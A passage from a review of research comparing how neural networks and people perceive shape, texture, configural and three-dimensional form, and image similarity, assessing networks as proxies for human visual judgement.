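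Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics stay the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes such as bottles. Burgert and colleagues limit texture to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of parts as local shape. If a network recognised a bear from a muzzle, an ear and some fur, wherever these appeared in the picture, it would look like reliance on texture under the first definition but reliance on shape under the second. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that recognises objects mostly from small and medium-sized fragments.

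### Scoring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict test. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. Each test image conveys only one of the two cues. People agreed on these images much more often than on the cue-conflict images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

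The score uses all of a network's labels. If the correct label comes in place $r_i$ on the network's ranked list for image $i$, the network's sensitivity to a cue over $N$ images is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A network that ranks the correct label first, second and fourth on three images has a sensitivity of $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58$. Kim and colleagues report sensitivity separately for shape and texture, which distinguishes a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither. They also divide each sensitivity by the sum of the two to get a preference for each cue.

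On REFINED-BIAS, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The effects of training methods also differ between the two tests. Adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny deliberate changes in its input, raised shape preference on the cue-conflict images more than methods designed to promote shape did. On REFINED-BIAS, it had no significant effect on preference and did not increase sensitivity to either shape or texture. The increase on the cue-conflict images was probably another case of the ratio improving without the network recognizing shape any better.

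The new test, however, uses images in which shape and texture don't conflict, so it measures only how well a network can use each cue alone. A network that can use both might still follow texture when they disagree. The measured preference also depends on how easy the chosen categories are. Kim and colleagues selected categories that people and ordinary networks recognise well by one cue or the other, which probably moves a typical network's preference towards 0.5. ResNet-50's 0.49 is therefore weak evidence that it weighs the two cues as people do.

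### Whether convolution causes the bias

Kayyam (2026) defends the original conclusion in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). He goes further by arguing that texture bias comes from the design of CNNs that process an image in a single forward pass, and that more data will not remove it. Their filters cover small areas, and pooling, which summarises the responses in a neighbourhood, discards exact positions. According to the paper's abstract, which carries the title *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, apparent evidence for shape bias usually reflects sensitivity to local contours, which researchers have mistaken for an understanding of overall shape.

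Kayyam's experiment uses simple pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. In the 5,000 training pictures, squares always have a striped texture and circles a dotted one, so a network can solve the task using either shape or texture. The networks scored nearly perfectly on new pictures with the same pairing, but classified by texture in a conflict test where the squares were dotted and the circles striped. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Putting the texture only on the object did not remove the preference, so the background problem can't explain all of it.

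This is good evidence that networks can rely on texture even when shape is a perfect guide, but weaker evidence that convolution is the reason. Two of the other networks Kayyam tested, a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network, are not built around convolution and also did better with texture alone. The texture-only pictures were also textured all over, so they contained more texture than the training pictures. In the training results of Hermann and colleagues, and of Geirhos and colleagues before them, the same ResNet-50 design scored anywhere from about 20% to 81% depending on its training pictures, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias. Kayyam replies that such training changes the behaviour but leaves the mechanism intact, so the bias returns on unfamiliar images. This would be a serious problem for a proxy used on new kinds of picture, but less so for one used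 on pictures like those in tests it has already passed.

### What survives the criticism

Standard ImageNet classifiers differ from people in how they use shape and texture. Removing fine detail reduces their accuracy far more than it reduces people's, and in many images where shape and texture conflict, they follow texture while people follow shape. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the original images favour texture for networks and make texture hard for people to recognise. The difference also varies with training. Of the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people overall, so findings about a 2015 classifier such as ResNet-50 are a poor guide to newer networks.

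The shape-bias score is a poor way to choose a proxy among them, because it can rise while a model's error consistency with people falls. In the comparison by Jaini and colleagues, adding noise during training and testing raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78%, but lowered its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18. Using one caption per category instead of 80 raised CLIP's shape bias from 57% to 80%, but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 55% and its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.26.

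## Whether networks perceive the form of a whole object

A network that labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin "cat" has given the shape answer, but it may have used only the two pointed ears. Configural shape is the arrangement of an object's parts relative to one another, as distinct from the edges, corners and bits of outline within each part. Cutting up a picture of a cat and gluing the ears below the paws preserves most of the local outline but destroys the configural shape. A network that detects ears and paws anywhere in a picture could therefore have a high shape bias and still miss their arrangement. If such a network were used as a proxy for people in rating generated pictures, it might rate a dog with a leg growing out of its neck as normal, an error people would notice at once.

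### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

Early results looked favourable to networks. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs predicted people's shape judgements on several test sets where older models had mostly failed. The networks also named about 40% of silhouettes correctly. But they could have done all of this using only local pieces of outline.

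In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested whether two early convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, relied on overall form or local edges. The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, but they did recognise some silhouettes. The researchers scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which destroyed the overall form but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In a separate test, the researchers kept the overall form and altered the local contours. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the networks no longer classified them accurately.

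The study concluded that the networks had no access to global shape at all. This is a strong claim, because the experiment used silhouettes the networks already recognised, and these were probably the ones whose local edges gave the category away. The experiment is good evidence of how the networks recognised those silhouettes, but weaker evidence of what they could do with others.

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested the same idea with a simpler change. They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This made the animals harder for people to recognise but hardly affected the convolutional networks. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi and colleagues note two limits of this test: flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a plain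 black silhouette can hide subtle differences in how the parts fit together.

Another way to separate overall form from detail is to describe an outline as a sum of waves. The slow waves set the overall proportions, and the fast ones add small bumps and notches. Baker, Wilder and Elder report in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* that people are much more sensitive to the slow waves than networks trained on ImageNet are.

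### Object anagrams

Doshi and colleagues avoided silhouettes by making object anagrams, pairs of pictures that contain the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. Because both pictures contain the same colours, textures and fragments, a viewer can tell the animals apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

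Each pair was made with an image generator that removes noise step by step. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the current picture as a picture of a wolf, and the noise in a copy with the 16 pieces rearranged as a picture of an elephant. The program puts the second prediction back into the original order, adds it to the first and uses the sum to update the picture. Gradually, the pieces come to form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

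The dataset has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. Its measure, the Configural Shape Score (CSS), is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs in which both pictures are named correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Scoring pairs matters because a network that ignores arrangement will give both pictures the same label. It could label one picture in every pair correctly, for 50% accuracy on single pictures, but its CSS would be zero. Random guessing among nine animals gives a CSS of $1/9 \times 1/9$, or about 1.2%.

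Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks and a group of people on the same pictures. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. The best networks came close to the human score.

| Network | How it was trained | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33, limited to fragments 33 pixels wide | Category labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Category labels | 23.6% |
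| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Self-supervised | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, a vision transformer | Images with text | 77.8% |

The highest scores all came from transformers trained with images and text or by self-supervision. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of these scores. The label-trained ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network have similar ImageNet accuracy, at 76% and 75%, but SigLIP named both pictures correctly in 56 of the 72 pairs and ViT-B/16 in only 17. The BagNet result rules out the possibility that networks recognise the animals only from the new edges created where the rearranged pieces meet. BagNet-33 can detect these edges and reaches 61% on ImageNet, but it solved only four pairs.

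Networks trained on stylised pictures or with adversarial training had much higher shape biases than their ordinary counterparts, but about the same CSS. Across all 86 networks the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. CSS predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. It correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on noisy pictures, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and at 0.76 with relying on the object rather than its background, compared with 0.32.

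Part of the gap between networks may come from the style of the pictures. The prompts asked for paintings in simple black paint on grey, and training sets drawn from across the internet probably contain far more paintings than the ImageNet photographs used to train other networks. The readouts also differed, since SigLIP chose between written category names while most of the others used a trained classification layer. These differences make the exact ranking uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why some networks solved more than three times as many pairs as others.

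### How the successful networks use arrangement

A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. In every layer, a step called attention updates each patch's numbers using those of other patches, near or far. Information about arrangement has to pass through this step, so Doshi and colleagues could block some of the connections between patches to find out where it matters.

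When each patch in the middle layers of DINOv2-B/14 could draw only on patches up to one or two steps away, the CSS fell sharply. Letting patches draw only on more distant ones hardly changed the score. Restricting the early or late layers had much less effect. The label-trained ViT-B/16 has the same kind of attention but a low CSS, and it depended less on distant patches, so having long-range connections is evidently not enough to make a network use them.

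Doshi and colleagues then compared embeddings, which is closer to how many proxies work. They used 60 pairs of pictures for each of three conditions: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming different animals, and different pieces forming the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made from the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle layers, pictures of the same animal began to grow more alike, and by the last layer, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces remained the most similar through the final layer.

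ResNet-50's embeddings of a wolf and an elephant would therefore be close together if the two were built from the same fragments. People asked which pictures show similar things would presumably not match these two. The same property could be an advantage in judging whether two pictures share a material or a painting style.

### Silhouettes and broken contours

Unlike anagrams, which rearrange an image's pieces, other experiments keep the arrangement and remove most of the detail. In a study published in *iScience* in 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of different designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories so that each version kept a different kind of information. Some versions were solid black silhouettes, and others were patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline. A third set filled the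 picture with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but removed the single large outline. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a news report on the study, no network fully reproduced the human pattern across these conditions, and all of them did worse than people on the silhouettes.

With so many networks tested, the result probably isn't due to an unlucky choice of model. Still, a silhouette contains both the overall form and the local outline, and it looks unlike most training photographs. A low score on silhouettes therefore isn't enough to tell whether a network had trouble with the form, the outline or the unfamiliar kind of image.

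Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of objects into fragments in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. Contour integration is how people join separate fragments into a continuous outline, as they do when a fence hides parts of an animal. Fifty people looked at objects from 12 categories for 200 milliseconds each. Half saw outlines made of short line segments that followed the contour, and the other half saw outlines made of dots, which have no direction. The number of fragments rose in nine steps from 12% of the maximum to 100%, and the experiment ended with complete outlines and colour photographs.

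People's accuracy rose steadily with the number of fragments. If $x$ is the percentage of fragments shown, it roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.29 \ln x - 0.51,$$

which means that every doubling of the fragments added about 20 percentage points. Pretrained networks used as they were gained about 3 points per doubling. Lonnqvist and colleagues also gave networks a new final layer, trained on 120 other fragmented pictures, and this raised the gain to about 6 points. With all the fragments in place, the fitted curves give about 83% for people, 44% for networks with the new layer and 15% for networks without it, where guessing would give 8%. Most networks did about as well as people on complete outlines, so the gaps in the outline, and not the lack of colour or texture, must have caused the difficulty.

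One exception was GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, which scored close to people without extra training. Like people, networks did better with line segments than with dots. Segments show direction, which helps a viewer work out which fragments belong together, so this suggests that many networks do some contour integration, though much less effectively than people do. When Lonnqvist and colleagues trained networks directly on the task, the networks acquired this preference for segments, and their shape bias rose above that of networks trained specifically to use shape.

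### Shape in three dimensions

When an object turns, its outline changes but its form stays the same. People can use shading to work out that form. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested whether networks do too. They rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 angles and covered each view with 100 textures taken from other objects. One version of each picture kept the shading and the shadows the object cast on itself, and the other was flat.

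People named the shape correctly in 87% of flat pictures and 92% of shaded ones. The five networks averaged 35% on flat pictures and about 46% on shaded ones, so earlier tests with flat shapes had somewhat understated the networks' ability. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for objects seen from behind or from other unusual angles, but made no significant difference for familiar angles. The networks gained more from shading at familiar angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points).

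Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to build a three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern to match against their training pictures. The inference about people is less secure than it looks. They already named 95% of the flat pictures correctly from familiar angles, so shading could hardly have helped them there, whereas the networks had far more room to improve.

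Cutler and colleagues raised a vision transformer's accuracy at naming the shaded shapes from 62% to 97.7% by retraining only its last layer on pictures with misleading textures. The network must already have been extracting useful shape information but giving it too little weight, as supporters of training on human data would expect. However, the test pictures showed the same 100 objects as the training pictures, so the network may have learned to recognise those objects instead of shapes in general.

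The clearest success for networks comes from a different kind of training, in which a network learns from pictures of the same scene taken from several places. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested such networks in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. The best of them, VGGT, learns to predict how far away each point is and where each camera stood. It also estimates how precise its depth predictions are, and this confidence is high when it can match points between two pictures.

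In the test, two of three pictures show the same object from different angles, and the task is to find the third, which shows a different object. Bonnen and colleagues ran every pair of pictures through VGGT, averaged its confidence over all the points, and chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest average confidence. Suppose the confidence is 8 for two views of the same chair, and 3 and 2 when each of those views is paired with a different chair. The averages for the three pictures are then 5.5, 5 and 2.5, so the method chooses the picture of the different chair. VGGT was not trained on this task or on human answers.

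Bonnen and colleagues compared VGGT with more than 300 people, who completed about 25,000 trials on familiar objects and invented shapes. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9% and VGGT scored 83.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, a single-image network, scored 28.5%. Each trial had three options, so these scores correspond to about 86%, 89% and 52% correct.

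Many of the trials that were hard for people were also hard for VGGT. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence separated the odd picture from the others. People were right 63% of the time in the least clear group and 92.5% in the clearest. They also took longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers. The correlation between the layer at which VGGT solved a trial and human response time was 0.80 across groups of trials, but only 0.16 across single trials after controlling for VGGT's confidence. VGGT therefore predicts which kinds of trial people find hard better than it predicts individual responses.

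This is strong evidence against the claim that networks can't perceive three-dimensional form as accurately as people do, but it covers only one kind of judgement. VGGT finds matching points on the same physical object, which doesn't involve recognising that two different chairs have the same general form. It also processes both pictures together, whereas most similarity proxies compute an embedding for each picture separately and then compare the embeddings.

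### Architecture, training or scale

A network's architecture limits its ability to perceive the form of a whole object. A network like BagNet never combines distant parts of a picture, so it cannot use their arrangement. Jarvers and Neumann (2023) report in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information in one direction from layer to layer, fail to integrate shape across the whole picture. They found that adding connections that skip layers or feed back into earlier ones produced only weak selectivity for shape. Kayyam concludes that the field needs new architectures that support global integration and reasoning about relations.

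But the anagram results make it hard to attribute the networks' failures mainly to architecture. The label-trained ViT-B/16 and SigLIP's ViT-B/16 share a basic design, yet one solved three times as many pairs as the other. Architecture family also mattered relatively little in the contour study. Cutler and colleagues did find that a transformer with long-range attention relied on texture least and one whose attention covers only small windows relied on it most, but they note that the long-range network had also trained on about 300 times as many images.

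The evidence that scale helps is stronger for broken contours. Across 1,038 networks, Lonnqvist and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on fragmented objects and the number of training images, compared with 0.33 for the computation used per image. Only networks trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy. Adding data to an already large network probably helps less than the correlation suggests, because the comparison includes small networks trained on a few hundred images, which would do badly on almost any task. The largest training sets also tend to include text, so the effect of more data is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of training.

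More data and larger networks have not been enough to match human perception of three-dimensional shape. Even the largest DINOv2 network that Bonnen and colleagues tested reached only about half of people's accuracy. VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage, so its additional layers and its training on multiple views must account for its much better result. That training changed both the task and the data, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Multi-view training isn't always sufficient, since none of the three other multi-view networks they tested reached the human level.

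Current evidence suggests that the gap between networks and people comes mainly from training, provided that the architecture can connect distant parts of a picture. The right training depends on the judgement being modelled. DINOv2 does well on anagrams, where it has to recognise a familiar animal from the arrangement of its parts, but poorly at deciding whether two views show the same object. VGGT is a better proxy for the second judgement, even though it was never trained to name anything.

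## Whether more accurate networks judge more like people

Many of the failures described so far come from older networks, and newer ones recognise objects far more accurately. If networks judge more like people as they become more accurate, those failures will become less common, and anyone who needs a proxy can pick the most accurate network available. Otherwise, a more accurate network may be a worse proxy than the one it replaces, and validation of the older network will not apply to it.

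### Similarity judgements and the inverse U

Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers agreed better with people on BAPPS, the dataset of small distorted image patches introduced with LPIPS, but they tested only early networks. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022), Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues extended the comparison to modern networks. They trained ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches. For each network, they computed the uncalibrated LPIPS distance and counted how many human choices that distance matched.

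All the standard modern networks beat the hand-made formulas but did worse than AlexNet, which matched 68.9% of human choices. The more accurate networks tended to agree less with people. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of photographs correctly and matched 68.5% of human choices, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and matched 67.2%. Removing layers from a ResNet raised agreement, which peaked at 69.1% with six layers. Below six layers, both accuracy and agreement fell. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 agreed with people about equally often, although their accuracies differed by 45 percentage points.

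Kumar and colleagues then trained 722 networks, varying their width, depth, training time and other settings. In most of these comparisons, agreement with human judgments rose with accuracy up to a peak and then fell. Agreement was highest in networks that classified only 20% to 40% of photographs correctly. Stopping training early was usually the most effective way to raise agreement.

| Network | Agreement after full training | Best agreement during training |
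|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| ViT-B/8, a vision transformer | 67.6% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/4, a larger vision transformer | 67.9% | 68.4% |

An untrained network already scores 64.3% and a single human rater only 73.9%, so the 1.5 points between the fully trained ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 are about a sixth of that range. Averaging each layer's responses over the whole patch before comparing them brought an early-stopped ResNet-6 to 70.2%, as high as an AlexNet trained directly on the BAPPS judgements.

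Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline, and none accounted for it. If ResNet-200 had learned to ignore distortions because they don't change an object's category, the difference between its distances to the patch people judged closer and the one they judged further away should have shrunk. That difference stayed fairly constant during training while the network's agreement with people fell. Accurate networks might also keep the useful features in a single layer, but deeper ResNets did worse even at their best layer. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but didn't close it. Reliance on fine detail didn't explain the decline either, since ResNet-6 relied on it more than ResNet-200 did.

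Fitting a layer of weights to human judgements reduced the gap between those two networks from 1.5 points to 0.8. Some of the decline therefore seems to come from the way more accurate networks weight their features, which training on human data can correct.

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, found a similar decline on the TID2013 image-quality ratings. They again correlated each network's distances with the ratings, using networks from a collection of more than 50,000 pretrained vision transformers that differ in size and training.

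Larger transformers agreed less with people. Using ten times as many different training photographs hardly changed agreement if the total number of images seen stayed the same, but repeating photographs more often lowered it, especially in the largest networks. Stronger augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, also lowered agreement. This makes sense because augmentation teaches a network to give an altered picture the same label as the original, whereas a quality metric has to detect the change. But Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used only the encoder's output. In other networks, earlier layers have predicted quality ratings better, so a large transformer may still contain the relevant information in those layers.

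### Brain responses and the regions people use

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report a reversal on three other measures. On Brain-Score, the best networks' fit to neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys improved until ImageNet accuracy reached about 70%, then declined. At the peak, these networks explained about half of the variance in the responses.

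The second measure used recordings of neurons in monkeys looking at different parts of natural photographs. Linsley and colleagues compared these recordings with hundreds of networks from a public library, 111 of which classified photographs about as accurately as people and four of which did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted the recordings no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

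The third measure compared the parts of a picture that people and networks use to recognise an object. People marked the regions they found most informative, and for each network the researchers computed how strongly its decision depended on each pixel. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people most closely, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the maps less well. Training networks to rely on the regions people had marked also improved their fit to IT, so the decline is not an inevitable result of learning to classify photographs.

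Other researchers find that the fit to the brain levels off but does not fall. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They described the fit $S$ as a function of the amount of pretraining $X$:

$$S = E - A\,(X + c)^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the level at which the fit stops improving, and $A$, $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from the data. With positive constants, this curve can flatten but never fall, so it cannot be used to detect a decline in fit. A separate comparison of fit with accuracy is therefore more informative. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet or EcoSet, the more accurate ones had a higher average fit, with smaller gains at the highest accuracies.

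The two groups may disagree because they averaged over different brain areas and selected networks differently. The range of accuracies probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because one of the small transformers that Gokce and colleagues used classifies 78% of photographs correctly, well above the 70% at which the Brain-Score decline begins. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) gives another reason not to put much weight on small rises or falls. In its comparison with human brain scans, very different networks scored practically the same. The best networks predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did, so the test had little power to rank them.

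For a proxy, matching human behaviour matters more than matching brain data, and the two need not improve together. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that networks' match to human object recognition kept improving with scale after their fit to the brain had levelled off. Even *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), which argued earlier for a reversal, accepts that larger and more accurate networks capture many aspects of behaviour better.

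### Whether accurate networks make human mistakes

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, networks trained on larger datasets came closer to human accuracy on altered images, but a large gap in error consistency remained. Machine Learning for Science (2022), a research blog, reports that none of the most successful networks had a particularly biologically realistic design, and that large training sets helped much more than biologically inspired learning methods.

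Klein and colleagues reanalysed the results for 52 networks and confirmed that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people. A vision transformer trained with CLIP's method ranked first, but the ranking was less certain because every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. In a similar analysis of Brain-Score, any of the top ten networks could have been second best. These data are enough to distinguish a poor network from a good one, but not to determine whether likeness to people rises or falls with accuracy among the best networks.

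Differences in accuracy also limit error consistency. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates that no network could exceed 0.674 on this benchmark, a limit reached at 67% accuracy, and that the limit falls as accuracy rises further. Some loss of consistency at high accuracy is therefore unavoidable, but it still matters when a network is used to predict people's errors.

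The same study made a network more human-like without retraining it, by blurring its test pictures. The network was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained on images with text.

| Viewer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 78% | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 75% | 0.35 |
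| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred pictures | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring lowered the network's accuracy to the human level and closed about three-fifths of its gap in consistency. Imagen's low resolution may also explain its human-like errors, since OpenCLIP, which is not a generator, had higher consistency than Imagen when given pictures shrunk to the same size.

The best amount of blur removed about as much fine detail as human vision loses when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. People who rate images at leisure see more detail, so the same blur could make a network a worse proxy for them. The researchers chose the blur strength using the benchmark itself, so 0.37 is probably slightly optimistic.

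*LAION-C* (2025) tested networks on a newer set of distorted images, designed for networks trained on web-scale data. The networks' error consistency with people still ranged only from 0.15 to 0.45.

### Silhouettes, colours and newer models

Athreya and Malladi tested newer models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on four tasks that involve grouping what one sees. In the silhouette task, the model had to choose which of 16 objects a solid black shape represented. They compared its answers on 80 silhouettes with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. They show that error consistency can also be written as

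$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - \text{expected agreement}},$$

where $m$ is 1 if the model named a silhouette correctly and 0 if it did not, and $p$ is the share of the ten people who did. The score is high when the model succeeds on the silhouettes that people find easy and fails on those they find hard.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person. Thirty of those 34 had lower error consistency with people than people had with each other. The other four (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro) are all closed models, and they reached the human level of error consistency.

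| Viewer | Silhouettes named correctly | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |

Accuracy and error consistency were only weakly related across the 45 models, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Newer versions weren't reliably more human-like. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 but had much lower consistency, though the test was small. But GPT-5.4-Pro had both the highest accuracy of all 45 models and human-level consistency.

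All of these figures are uncertain because they come from only 80 silhouettes. For most of the 34 models that beat the human average, the 95% interval for accuracy includes that average. Consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so the human level of 0.489 is an average over very different individuals. Picking the top four of 45 noisy scores also favours models that were lucky on this set. The results are good evidence that many accurate models make different mistakes from people, but weaker evidence that these four would match people on a new set of silhouettes.

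Success on one task also did little to predict success on the others. The other three tasks were picking the odd colour out of three, counting the colours in a scatterplot, and picking the odd object out of three. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, matched people's choice of odd object only 40% of the time, compared with 39% for always giving the same numbered answer. Its silhouette score would therefore be a poor reason to use it as a stand-in for people when judging which objects belong together.

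Larger models seem to predict some human judgements better. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared 25 image and video generators and 12 encoders with human ratings of how natural pictures look. Among the generators, agreement with people correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.80 for pictures testing illumination and 0.63 for pictures testing the Thatcher effect. The rank correlation for the Thatcher pictures was only 0.38, so a few models may account for much of that trend. Among the encoders, the correlations were −0.11 for illumination and 0.38 for the Thatcher pictures, and with 12 encoders neither is clearly different from zero.

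### Changing only the training objective

The networks compared so far usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a difference in likeness. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* kept the design and training data fixed within each experiment and varied only the objective. Discriminative training teaches a network which label fits an image, and generative training teaches it which images are probable. One network can learn both. If $f_y(x)$ is its score for label $y$ on image $x$, then

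$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The first expression is an ordinary classifier's probability for the label, and the second uses the same scores to estimate how probable the image is. A setting $\alpha$ controls the mix, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training. The researchers trained networks at 11 settings and compared them with people on six benchmarks. A mixture always matched people best, though the best $\alpha$ varied. It was about 0.3 for using the same image regions as people, 0.5 for judging gloss, 0.6 for comparing BAPPS patches, and 0.8 for reproducing how people disagree when labeling ambiguous pictures.

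In the study that Anderson, Storrs and Fleming described, the supervised and unsupervised networks differed in design as well as in training. In the later gloss study, which held the design fixed, purely discriminative training did better than purely generative training, and an even mixture of the two did better than either of the original networks. Part of the unsupervised network's advantage in the earlier study therefore probably came from its design, not from learning without labels.

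Mixtures won on all six benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Nine of the 11 settings were mixtures, so if the setting made no difference and the winner on each benchmark were random, mixtures would still win all six about 30% of the time, because $(9/11)^6 \approx 0.30$. A purely generative network also never learns to assign labels, so it is bound to do badly on benchmarks that require them. The gloss and patch comparisons are more convincing because they can use the network's internal features instead of its labels. Even the best mixtures had lower error consistency with people than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which learned from far more data.

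### Training type or accuracy

Accuracy helps predict how closely weak networks match human judgments, since untrained or barely trained ones match them poorly on almost any task. Among capable networks, the type of training is usually a better predictor. When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks on odd-one-out choices, the training objective mattered much more than ImageNet accuracy. In Athreya and Malladi's tests, the self-supervised DINOv2 was the best encoder for colours and CLIP was the best for objects, although the two had similar accuracy on silhouettes.

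Training type is still only a rough guide to how well a model matches people. Among the more accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues studied, neither training data nor architecture explained the differences in fit to the brain. Models from the same company can also differ widely. On the colour task, Claude Opus 4.5 matched people 31% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 matched them 71%. A team that replaces a validated proxy with a newer or more accurate model therefore needs to compare the new model with people on the judgement it will stand in for.

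## Whether networks and people notice the same changes

A network can judge most pictures as people do and still respond to the wrong changes in them. If someone alters a picture, the network may score the two versions as nearly identical when people see an obvious difference (a false match), or as far apart when people see no difference (a false alarm). In image compression, relying on a metric that produces false matches will leave visible damage in the pictures, while false alarms will lead engineers to use data on details nobody can see. Ordinary test sets contain few clear cases of either error, so researchers build images to find them.

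### Images that a network treats as the same

Two lights with different mixes of wavelengths can look identical to people because they produce the same responses in the eye's three types of colour sensor. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image built to produce nearly the same internal response in a network as another image.

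To make one, the researchers chose a layer of the network and recorded its responses $A$ to a photograph. They then started from an image of random noise, which produced responses $A'$, and adjusted its pixels step by step to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

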